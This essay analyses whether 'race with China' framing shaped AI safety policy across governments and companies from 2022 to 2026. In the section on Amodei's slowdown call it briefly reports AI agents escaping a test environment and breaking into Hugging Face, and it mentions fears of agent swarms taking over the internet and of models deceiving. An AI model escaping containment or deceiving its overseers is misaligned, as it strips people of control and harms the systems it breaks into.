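The veto message does not mention China or any other foreign competitor, and the word "race" appears only once, in the phrase "we race to regulate a technology still in its infancy" (Newsom, 2024). Newsom objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

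Newsom may have been influenced by an argument he left out, but he had little reason to omit it, since politicians in both parties used it openly. He raised national security himself when he rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating it. If fear of China had influenced him, that passage was the obvious place to mention it.

Concern for California's own economy, including the risk of losing jobs and companies to Texas, explains the veto more simply than competition with China does. Newsom pointed out that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill amid concerns that it would hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

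Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in a statement that Newsom had criticized it both for not going far enough and for going too far. These conflicting criticisms might mean that Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were not his real ones. But pressure from local companies would explain that as well as the China argument would, so the veto is very weak evidence that race framing worked.

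### The repeal of Biden's order

Executive Order 14110 required, among other things, that developers of the most powerful models give the government their safety-test results. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement that called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". A White House fact sheet quoted by Abiri described the old requirements as "onerous" and a threat to "American technological leadership".

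These documents are better evidence of Trump's motives than the justifications his officials gave later, such as DeepSeek's success, because they date from the same week as the repeal. They show that supremacy language was part of the case for repeal from the start. They also show a motive unrelated to speed, since the replacement order called for AI systems free from "ideological bias".

Republicans had already promised in their July 2024 platform to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. That passage did not mention China. Trump also revoked the order in a batch of 78 of Biden's executive actions, most of which had nothing to do with AI. The repeal would probably have happened without any talk of an AI race. Such talk may have had more influence on the replacement, because Trump could have simply dropped the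 old requirements but instead made dominance the official goal of AI policy.

### The Action Plan

By July 2025 few federal AI safety rules remained for the Action Plan to remove, so its deregulatory provisions mostly concerned other federal rules and state AI laws. It told agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had opened under Biden. It also told agencies that fund AI projects to consider whether a state's AI laws would make the funding less effective.

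The plan opens with the race and gives winning it as a reason to remove "red tape". But in January 2025 Trump had ordered federal agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. The administration was cutting rules in every field, including many where nobody claims to be racing China, so it would very likely have cut AI rules even without the race framing.

Google had asked for a national law to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI had warned that a patchwork of rules could undermine American leadership. The plan gave the companies only part of what they wanted, because a president cannot override state laws without Congress. This partial match is consistent with lobbying, with race framing, and with officials having already agreed with the companies.

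Race framing may have had more effect on which safety measures were kept. The plan kept, and in places expanded, work on biological weapons and on testing models for national security risks, which fits the idea of a contest with an enemy. But its removal of misinformation and diversity from federal safety guidance seems to reflect a political objection to those topics more than race framing.

### Attempts to override state laws

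The longest-running test of the race argument is the campaign to pre-empt state AI laws, which would block rules like those in SB 1047 across the country. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Abiri notes that supporters warned America would lose the AI arms race to China without the ban. Senator Ted Cruz, its main advocate in the Senate, announced a hearing that month called "Winning the AI Race" and said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with "European-style regulations".

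The House vote is weak evidence that members found this persuasive, because the ban was a small part of a large bill on taxes and spending. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the ban was in it.

In July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an October 2026 overview of the dispute, attributes the defeat to objections about child safety and states' rights from both parties and from Republican governors. The vote is clear evidence that the race argument was not enough to save the ban, even in a Senate with a Republican majority. But the 99 senators did not necessarily all reject the argument. A compromise had collapsed shortly before the vote, and Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was certain to lose.

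Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that supporters made a new attempt in November. The table shows how their proposals changed.

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | Passed the House; Senate removed it in July |
| November 2025 | Revived language against enforcing state AI laws | Failed |
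| December 2025 | Executive order directing lawsuits against state laws and conditions on broadband grants | In effect, but cannot cancel a state law |
| March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress to override burdensome state laws | Not binding |
| June 2026 | Bipartisan House draft: three years of pre-emption, combined with federal safety duties | Introduced, but without enough support to pass |

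Trump's December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), opens by describing a race with adversaries for supremacy and says American companies must be free from cumbersome regulation to win it. The order created a task force of government lawyers to challenge state laws and required the Commerce Department to list the burdensome ones.

In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. According to Addicting Info, this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking people's race, sex and religion into account, which would violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. China was not part of that argument, which is unsurprising because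 "we must win" is not a legal ground for striking down a law. But an administration worried mainly about delays to frontier models would have had more reason to start with California's law on frontier developers than with Colorado's law on hiring and lending.

Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May 2026. Industry criticism had already delayed the original, and the new version dropped many of the provisions being challenged in court. Those pressures could explain the change even if the state's legislators weren't worried about China.

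The race also became a smaller part of the case for pre-emption. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes the White House's March 2026 framework as a non-binding list of recommendations whose underlying goal is to override state regulation. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the key recommendation was for Congress to pre-empt state laws that "impose undue burdens". Competitiveness was only one of the framework's five themes, along with child safety, communities, creators and censorship, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). Child safety had been one of the main objections to pre-emption in 2025, so the White House seems to have been trying to win over people whom the race argument had not persuaded.

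The House draft of June 2026 offered more of a compromise. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed blocking state laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years. In exchange, large developers would have to disclose and address "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group still thought the plan did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Supporters of pre-emption had moved from ten years with no federal safety duties to three years with some, even though they could have made the argument about China throughout.

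In September 2026, after new warnings from the industry about the dangers of its own models, McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) nevertheless reported that no bill had enough support. The Republican leaders it quoted gave different reasons for the lack of action:

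- Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves, and that halting AI development would cost America its edge over China.
- John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, cited a short timetable and other priorities.
- Cruz questioned whether the parties could agree on a bill.
- Trump called the danger a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

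Only Johnson's reason involved China. Trump's would apply even without a race, because someone who thinks the risk of an AI disaster is close to zero has no reason to accept a costly safety rule. By late October, Congress had still not passed a law overriding state AI rules.

### States that regulated anyway

While Congress argued, California adopted a frontier AI law, SB 53, also written by Wiener. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. According to Addicting Info, the largest developers must now publish how they manage safety risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

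Newsom could have made the race argument at least as easily in 2025 as in 2024, because DeepSeek's R1 and the Action Plan had come out in between. If fear of losing to China had driven his veto of SB 1047, it should also have been a reason to veto SB 53, though a weaker one, because SB 53 requires less. It relies on disclosure and has no equivalent of SB 1047's required safety tests or oversight board.

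Newsom's actions between the two bills also fit the reasons he gave. When he vetoed SB 1047, saying it lacked evidence, he asked a group of academics to study how the state should regulate frontier AI. Their June 2025 report recommended the kind of transparency that SB 53 requires. Newsom may also have preferred SB 53 because it cost California's companies less, an explanation that, like the first, doesn't depend on competition with China.

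State officials have continued to act against developers. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's office announced a lawsuit against OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The office alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards.

New York's RAISE Act is a similar case. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. The political fund Leading the Future had attacked the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, arguing that laws like his would help China win. The bill still became law, but Hochul obtained changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the largest penalty from $30 million to $3 million. Race framing may have contributed to these changes, but Hochul's wish to match California and ordinary lobbying over costs are enough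 to explain them. Illinois has since passed its own law on the largest developers.

Together, the state laws suggest that race framing has not made AI safety rules politically impossible in America. It could still have weakened them by discouraging legislators from proposing stricter bills. That effect would be hard to find, because there is no veto message recording the objections to a bill that was never proposed.

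### The chip export controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its stated reasons were that China could use such chips in advanced weapons and in human rights abuses. The controls count as a safety measure only in a broad sense, because they were meant to prevent harm from China's AI and did nothing to make American models safer. But they were a major restriction on American companies, and chipmakers lost sales because of them.

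The case that race framing influenced the decision is stronger here than for any of the others, because the events are documented and happened in the order that such influence would require. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI presented China's progress as a threat and recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. According to Transformer, several people from organizations that shared this view then worked on the policy in the White House. On September 16, 2022, three weeks before the controls, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan spoke at a meeting of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded after chairing the commission. Sullivan said America had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies but now needed "as large of a lead as possible".

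Sullivan's statement is more revealing than most public statements because he made it before the decision and described a change of goal. News about China's weapons might explain why officials wanted to deny its military certain chips, but it does not by itself explain why they wanted the largest possible lead, which reflects a view about what counts as winning. However, officials could have reached that view through intelligence about Chinese military plans, and nobody can tell how much the commission's presentation mattered without internal documents.

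Widespread fear of a race to AGI also cannot explain the first controls, though it is a popular explanation. Transformer connects Biden's containment policy partly to such fears, but reports that they spread among key officials after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a month after the first controls. Fear of losing a race to AGI may have motivated a few of the people who designed those controls, and it better explains why the administration later tightened them.

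Trump's officials later used the same race language to justify allowing more chip sales, so the frame alone cannot have determined the policy.

### China and the EU

China softened its AI rules in 2023. A draft regulation on generative AI, published in April, would have required services to get approval before launch and required their data and output to be true and accurate. The final version, in July, dropped the blanket licensing requirement and the accuracy requirement, and applied only to services for the public. Reuters called it "far less onerous" than the draft.

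Abiri presents the softening of the draft as a case of race framing changing rules in China. He cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. He also quotes Chinese leaders on the importance of AI, including President Xi Jinping, who said in 2018 that China should occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. But the government also removed demands that no company could meet, since no language model always produces accurate text. A weak economy and complaints from Chinese companies would have been reasons to soften the draft even without foreign rivals.

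The final rules were also fairly strict, keeping security assessments, algorithm registration and a duty to uphold "core socialist values". Beijing may have been willing to loosen rules to win a race, but it kept political control. Abiri acknowledges in a footnote that the evidence about China is "more circumstantial" than the American record, because outsiders have to infer officials' intentions from public messages and successive drafts.

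The EU is a clearer case of competition affecting rules, though not of an arms race. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It presented the delay as part of a package to simplify digital rules and make Europe more competitive. Earlier that year, it had said it aimed to make Europe a global leader in AI and had asked businesses how to make compliance easier.

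The official reasoning for the delay includes the competitive argument, but also a practical one. The technical standards that companies would need to comply were late, and enforcing the duties without them would have been difficult. American pressure may also have mattered. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". The delay did not suspend the separate duties for general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025 and cover the most serious risks. If European officials had feared losing a race to build the most powerful AI, they would have had more reason to suspend those duties first.

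Postponing AI rules may also do little to close Europe's technology gap. Abiri draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes the gap mainly to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labor markets.

### The case against the "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri opposes a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He describes its supporters as believing that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than any oversight could by reducing risk, and that a government should therefore win first and regulate later. He identifies three premises that must all be true for this to make sense, and disputes each one.

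Speed is worth a sacrifice only if it produces a lead that rivals can't quickly erase. Abiri cites Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese model there fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Knowledge spreads because researchers change jobs, companies publish models openly, and training becomes cheaper.

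The MMLU figure exaggerates the convergence, because two models near the top score will have similar scores however much they differ on harder tasks. But even if leads last only months, Abiri's conclusion does not necessarily follow. If mandatory tests take three months, they use up a sixth of an 18-month lead but three quarters of a four-month lead. A short lead makes winning less valuable, as Abiri argues, but it also makes each delay more likely to end the lead. An official who cares a great deal about being first could accept all of Abiri's evidence and become more hostile to rules.

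Sacrificing safety rules to win a race gains little unless the rules slow developers down substantially. Abiri argues that good rules often help. British financial companies that tested products under a regulator's supervision got authorization 40 percent faster than usual. After Congress reformed American drug regulation in 1992 and later years, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. A review of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation. Abiri accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

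This evidence shows that regulators can make rules less burdensome, but not that rules cause no delay. A drug company that waits 9.9 months for approval is much better off than one that waits 26.6, but it still waits longer than the estimated gap of several months between American and Chinese AI. In Abiri's closest example from AI, the Chinese technology company Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot chatbot for about six months while regulators completed a security assessment. This supports his point that China is no "wild west", but it also shows that a safety review can take about as long as the whole American lead. Later Chinese models cleared the process within weeks, so much of the delay may have come from the rules being new.

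Finally, being first has to make a country safer even after counting the new dangers of hasty development. Abiri expects AI without safeguards to help with cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term. In the medium term, he thinks it could help small groups make biological weapons, and in the long term, developers racing to build AGI might lose control of it. Rivals can steal or copy a model, so a country that builds dangerous capabilities quickly may also be building them for its adversaries. Meta's LLaMA model, for example, leaked in March 2023, soon after its release to selected researchers.

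This is his strongest point, because it does not depend on how long a lead lasts or how much rules cost. It applies best to rules that reduce the dangers he lists, such as security requirements that prevent theft of a model. A rule on bias in hiring would need a different defense.

### The deregulators' reply

Abiri sets out three answers from supporters of speed. The first is that someone will build AGI, so democracies should do so before authoritarian states can entrench their own values. He replies that a model without strong safeguards will soon be in other hands anyway. This is a stronger argument against publishing models or guarding them carelessly than against speed itself, since a government could race and still protect its companies' models.

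Safety researchers may need the most advanced models to learn how such systems fail, in which case rules that slow development also slow safety research. Abiri answers that researchers already have full access to current models and still can't fix known faults, such as deception. He also cites genetic engineering in the 1970s, when scientists paused some experiments, agreed on containment rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference, and then resumed. That precedent shows that caution need not end a field of research, but the scientists at Asilomar did not think a hostile state was months behind them.

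The third answer is that an early lead in AGI might grow because the system could help build its successor, while anyone could copy the leader's safety discoveries. If so, how quickly competitors caught up in 2024 would be a poor guide to the future. Abiri replies that treaties and early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology benefited the countries that followed them. None of those technologies could improve itself, so this reply does not really address the possibility of a system that can.

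A deregulator could also object that few people hold the view Abiri attacks. Someone who thinks "every month" of speed outweighs "any" reduction in risk would oppose all safety testing, but OpenAI and Anthropic both asked the government to help assess the national security risks of powerful models, and the Action Plan included such assessments. Deregulators argue that the burdens of particular rules outweigh the benefits. Refuting the extreme view doesn't settle that argument, which has to be judged rule by rule.

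### Influence or only use?

Abiri shows that politicians and companies use the race as an argument against rules, quoting Cruz, Vance, OpenAI, Google and many others. He also claims that the frame "drives a cycle of competitive deregulation at home", but his evidence for this is much thinner. He does not follow any decision from the first draft to the final text, or compare it with what officials would probably have done without the race frame. His most dramatic example is a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which he calls the "apotheosis" of the approach, but the Senate removed it almost unanimously.

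His explanation for the policy's survival weakens the claim further. He thinks it persists partly because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians like simple stories. If those interests can sustain a bad argument, they may also be able to produce the same decisions without it. He also says people tend to see situations as more competitive than they are. That tendency would give the frame real influence over officials who sincerely want security, but he gives no example of an official whose mind it changed.

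## Has race framing blocked a slowdown or talks between the United States and China?

Race framing has not stopped the United States and China from talking about AI. In September 2026 they agreed to a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, less than two weeks after President Trump dismissed a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins at AI wins. That argument may have helped block the slowdown, but Trump also denied that the danger was real, which would have been reason enough to refuse. The influence of race framing is easier to see in the proposal he rejected, which included a promise to keep America ahead of China.

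### The call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies, including his own, Anthropic, to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up drastically since the summer. The other was that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

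He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on safety. He was not asking anyone to stop training models. His plan had three steps:

1. Frontier developers give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
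3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step and could have slowed its own work without anyone's permission. The other two steps required action by the US government. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver because competitors that agree to limit their progress may break competition law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

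His rivals quickly agreed. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," and OpenAI's Sam Altman said "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development.

### What Washington said

Trump replied on September 13, within two days of the essay. He told reporters that America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. He accepted that "we can put guardrails", but said "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen". Soon afterwards he called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*.

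House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that AI needed guardrails but said that Congress would not lead on regulating its safety. He said that losing America's edge over China would be a "national security threat", and two days later he ruled out a moratorium for the same reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China.

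The race argument seems to have mattered least to Trump. He had dismissed fears of human extinction on September 10, before the essay came out, so he had reason to refuse a slowdown even without competition from China. Johnson and Bessent both conceded that AI needed some control, so their case against a slowdown depended more on fear of China. But Johnson also thought companies could regulate themselves, a view many Republicans hold about industries where there is no race with China.

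Johnson also objected to a moratorium, which Amodei had not proposed. A moratorium that only America observed would give China time to catch up, but Amodei had proposed slower progress, with limits on how much of the lead to give up. Governments can also reject a halt without competing with China for first place. According to Hsiao, European governments too said that halting AI was not an option.

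### What Washington decided

None of these remarks was a decision. The table compares what Amodei asked for with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at every frontier developer | A voluntary accord between the White House and six companies |
| An antitrust waiver and limits on the pace of progress | No waiver appears to have followed, and no law limits the pace |
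| Coordination with China on safety | A dialogue and an incident channel, with no limits on development |

Trump and the heads of the six companies presented the accord at the White House on September 29. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei described it more favorably, writing in November that it advocated steps similar to his evaluators. In August, the government had also set up a voluntary pre-release security review for advanced models.

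So the administration accepted safety measures that let the companies set their own pace and refused the one that would have slowed them down. Fear of losing a race and a general dislike of regulation would explain this equally well.

Congress did no more, but its inaction is poor evidence about the effect of race framing. Congress was already divided over AI before the essay appeared, and Republican leaders gave several reasons for doing nothing, only some of which concerned China. A *Politico* poll that month also found voters split on slowing down, so Congress had no clear direction from them.

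### A slowdown that keeps the lead

Amodei did not reject the race argument. He warned in his essay that not building AI could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and promised that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". He said democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing that lead, according to a Reuters report cited in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models.

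This condition limits how much time a slowdown can add. If American companies delay reaching a dangerous level of capability, they will still get there before Chinese companies only if the delay is shorter than their lead. In April, the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan put that lead at several months or more. Amodei wanted a year or two of extra time. If the lead isn't much longer than several months, America can get that time and stay ahead only if China slows down too.

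Export controls are one way to slow China without its consent. If *C* is 12 and *L* is 6, Chinese companies arrive in month 18, and the Americans can delay by just under 6 months and still arrive first. If controls cut the speed of Chinese progress by a third, Chinese companies arrive in month 27, and the Americans can delay by almost 15 months. The figures are invented, but they show why someone who sincerely wants a slowdown might also want to hold China back.

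The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese companies learn a good deal by copying American models, slower American progress would slow them too, and a cautious leader would have more time than calculated.

In a television interview that weekend, Amodei called the possibility that China would choose not to slow down the "toughest dilemma". In *The Race to What?*, a critical commentary, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard says Amodei does not explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination, or how China would react if America gained an overwhelming one. The second objection matters more for a slowdown, because a rival that expects to be dominated has a strong reason to speed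 up.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. It called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". It also supported coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls. Race framing is therefore compatible with a serious call for restraint, but it limits how far that restraint can go.

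### How Chinese state media read the debate

The *Global Times*, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, quoted Chinese experts who thought that the two American camps, the companies and the officials, were both trying to contain China and preserve American dominance (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down, and he predicted that no company would really slow down. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, said Americans assume that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

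Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to the slowdown debate with an official statement of position, criticizing "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Because a state newspaper can choose whom to quote, the experts' comments are better evidence of what the party wants readers to believe than of what Chinese leaders think in private.

The newspaper's evidence for American anxiety was selective too. It said the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed, and cited Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7 percent. In his case against deregulation, Abiri used a figure of 1.7 percent for February 2025. If both figures come from the same ranking, the gap had grown since then.

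Still, the reading has a basis in what Amodei wrote. He asked China to join a slowdown whose terms would leave it behind, and asked Washington to restrict China's access to chips in the meantime. A Chinese official who worried about AI accidents would struggle to win support for that in Beijing. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, told the newspaper that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages. But the objection isn't only to the wording, because the export controls would be an obstacle to a deal however mildly Americans described them.

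### The Paris statement

In February 2025, the United States refused to endorse the closing statement of the AI summit in Paris, where race language was common. Britain did not endorse it either, but about 60 countries did, including China. In his speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned other countries against technology deals with authoritarian governments.

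The speech makes it plausible that the race was one reason for the refusal. But the statement was not binding and would not have delayed any model, so a government worried only about losing time could have signed it. Its title included the words "inclusive and sustainable", and the administration was hostile to both themes at home, where it later had references to diversity and climate change removed from federal AI guidance. Britain gave a different explanation, that the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

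The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first of these summits in November 2023. It warned of catastrophic harm from AI, and they signed it even though American politicians were already talking about a race with China. The change of president explains the difference between 2023 and 2025 better than any change in how politicians talked about AI.

### The talks went ahead

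Race language did not stop the United States and China from talking in September 2026. Trump had just called the slowdown a conspiracy that helps China, and Chinese state media had called it containment. Yet on the weekend of September 19, Bessent was negotiating the incident channel with Chinese officials, days after saying that America must stay ahead. Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington later that week.

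In May 2026 Bessent argued that talks with China about AI were possible because the United States was ahead. On this view, racing and talking support each other, since the leader can negotiate without fear. But it also means that the United States should be less willing to talk as its lead shrinks, and should not give up the lead in a negotiation. China has the opposite incentive, because the side that is behind loses most by freezing the competition where it stands.

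The two governments had also reached an agreement earlier in their rivalry. In November 2024, two years after the first chip export controls, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

During Xi's visit, Trump called their meeting "one of Friendship, Strength, and Success". A week later, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He is probably choosing his words for each audience, which would make them a poor guide to what he will agree to.

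### What the talks have put in writing

The main document is a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released late on September 25. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported three results on AI:

- The two sides will call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.
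- They will hold a dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November.
- They will set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The document comes from one side, and Beijing did not immediately comment on it, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). It was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. For example, if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, these three points would not oblige Washington to report it.

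Trump and Xi had also arranged to meet in Shenzhen in November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They discussed AI again there, but no written limits on its development appear to have followed.

### Could the language have made the talks shallower?

The two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other, which slows neither of them down, but they have not agreed to any limits. Race framing could explain this, because it makes any limit look like a concession to the enemy. It could also weaken support for guardrails within a country before negotiators meet. A Chinese conference participant said that the first line of America's AI plan had undercut supporters of guardrails in China. Looking only for canceled meetings would miss this effect.

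That is one secondhand comment, and Beijing's later actions don't show whether it is true. China's plan that month called for global cooperation, and in Washington in 2026 Xi said that AI must develop under human control, but both statements were meant for foreign audiences. Better evidence would be a Chinese safety rule that officials drafted before July 2025 and then weakened, with a record of someone citing the American plan as the reason.

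The shallow results also have explanations other than race framing. The two countries really are rivals, Trump doubts the danger, and neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping a promise to slow down.

The Cold War suggests that verification matters a great deal. Some commentators compared the new incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set up that hotline in 1963, during a real arms race and only a few years after American politicians had warned of a missile gap. In 1972 they agreed to limit their missile forces, while still describing each other as enemies. By then each could count the other's missile silos from space. The United States and China cannot yet check each other's AI capabilities in a similar way.

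## Has race framing changed safety decisions inside AI companies?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each mentioned competition when loosening a safety commitment, but only Google described a rivalry between countries, while the other two wrote about competing developers. In 2026 OpenAI held back a model that did badly in the company's tests, and the Chinese company Moonshot gave up some of a new model's hacking ability, although both companies had strong competitors. The public evidence does not show that race framing decided any of these cases.

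| Date | Decision | Rivalry in the company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google removes its pledges on weapons and surveillance | National |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to lower safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones | Commercial |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Apparently commercial, plus a lack of regulation |
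| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some of its training | None |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | None |
| October 2026 | Moonshot removes cyberattack material from a model's training data | None |

The companies mentioned rivals in the three decisions that loosened a commitment but not in the three that added a precaution. This would probably be the pattern even if competition had influenced all six, because a company relaxing a promise needs a reason that sounds better than profit, whereas safety is enough to justify a precaution.

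### Google's pledge on weapons

Google made its pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven. It promised not to "design or deploy" AI for weapons or surveillance and not to pursue AI "likely to cause harm", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The 2025 version doesn't list prohibited uses. Google instead promises "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Outsiders could have checked fairly easily whether Google kept the old pledge, because selling targeting software to an army would have broken it. Under the new wording, the same sale might be acceptable if Google judged its oversight appropriate.

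In a blog post at the time, Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote, "There's a global competition taking place for AI leadership" (Fortune, 2025), and added that democracies should lead. This race framing is about countries, and it is connected to the decision because someone who thinks democracies must stay ahead in military AI has a reason to stop refusing weapons work.

But Google left readers to make that connection. Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025) reports that when Agence France-Presse asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to the post, which did not mention the dropped promises. A letter to Google published by the Office of Senator Markey complained that the closest the post came to mentioning them was a vague commitment to "pursue AI responsibly". EPIC, an American privacy group, called the change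 a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

The senator's letter also cites a November 2021 *WIRED* article with a headline about Google cozying up to the Pentagon. Google was therefore seeking military work more than three years before it dropped the pledge. A wish for contracts explains the whole period more simply than fear of China does, though Google may have had that fear all along.

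The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also retreated from earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. A shared belief in a race with China could explain this, but so could growing military budgets or seeing competitors win contracts. The French company Mistral is seeking defense partnerships too, so defense work evidently appeals to companies outside the two countries said to be racing.

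### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it must do when it finds them. A "High" ability could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" ability would create new kinds of threat. In the framework's first version, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it was becoming "even more careful" as its systems got closer to AGI.

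The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers what happens if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities but without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that type of risk, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
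- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause applies to a developer in any country and does not mention national leadership. The word "race" appears in it only in the phrase "race to the bottom on safety", which OpenAI says it wants to avoid.

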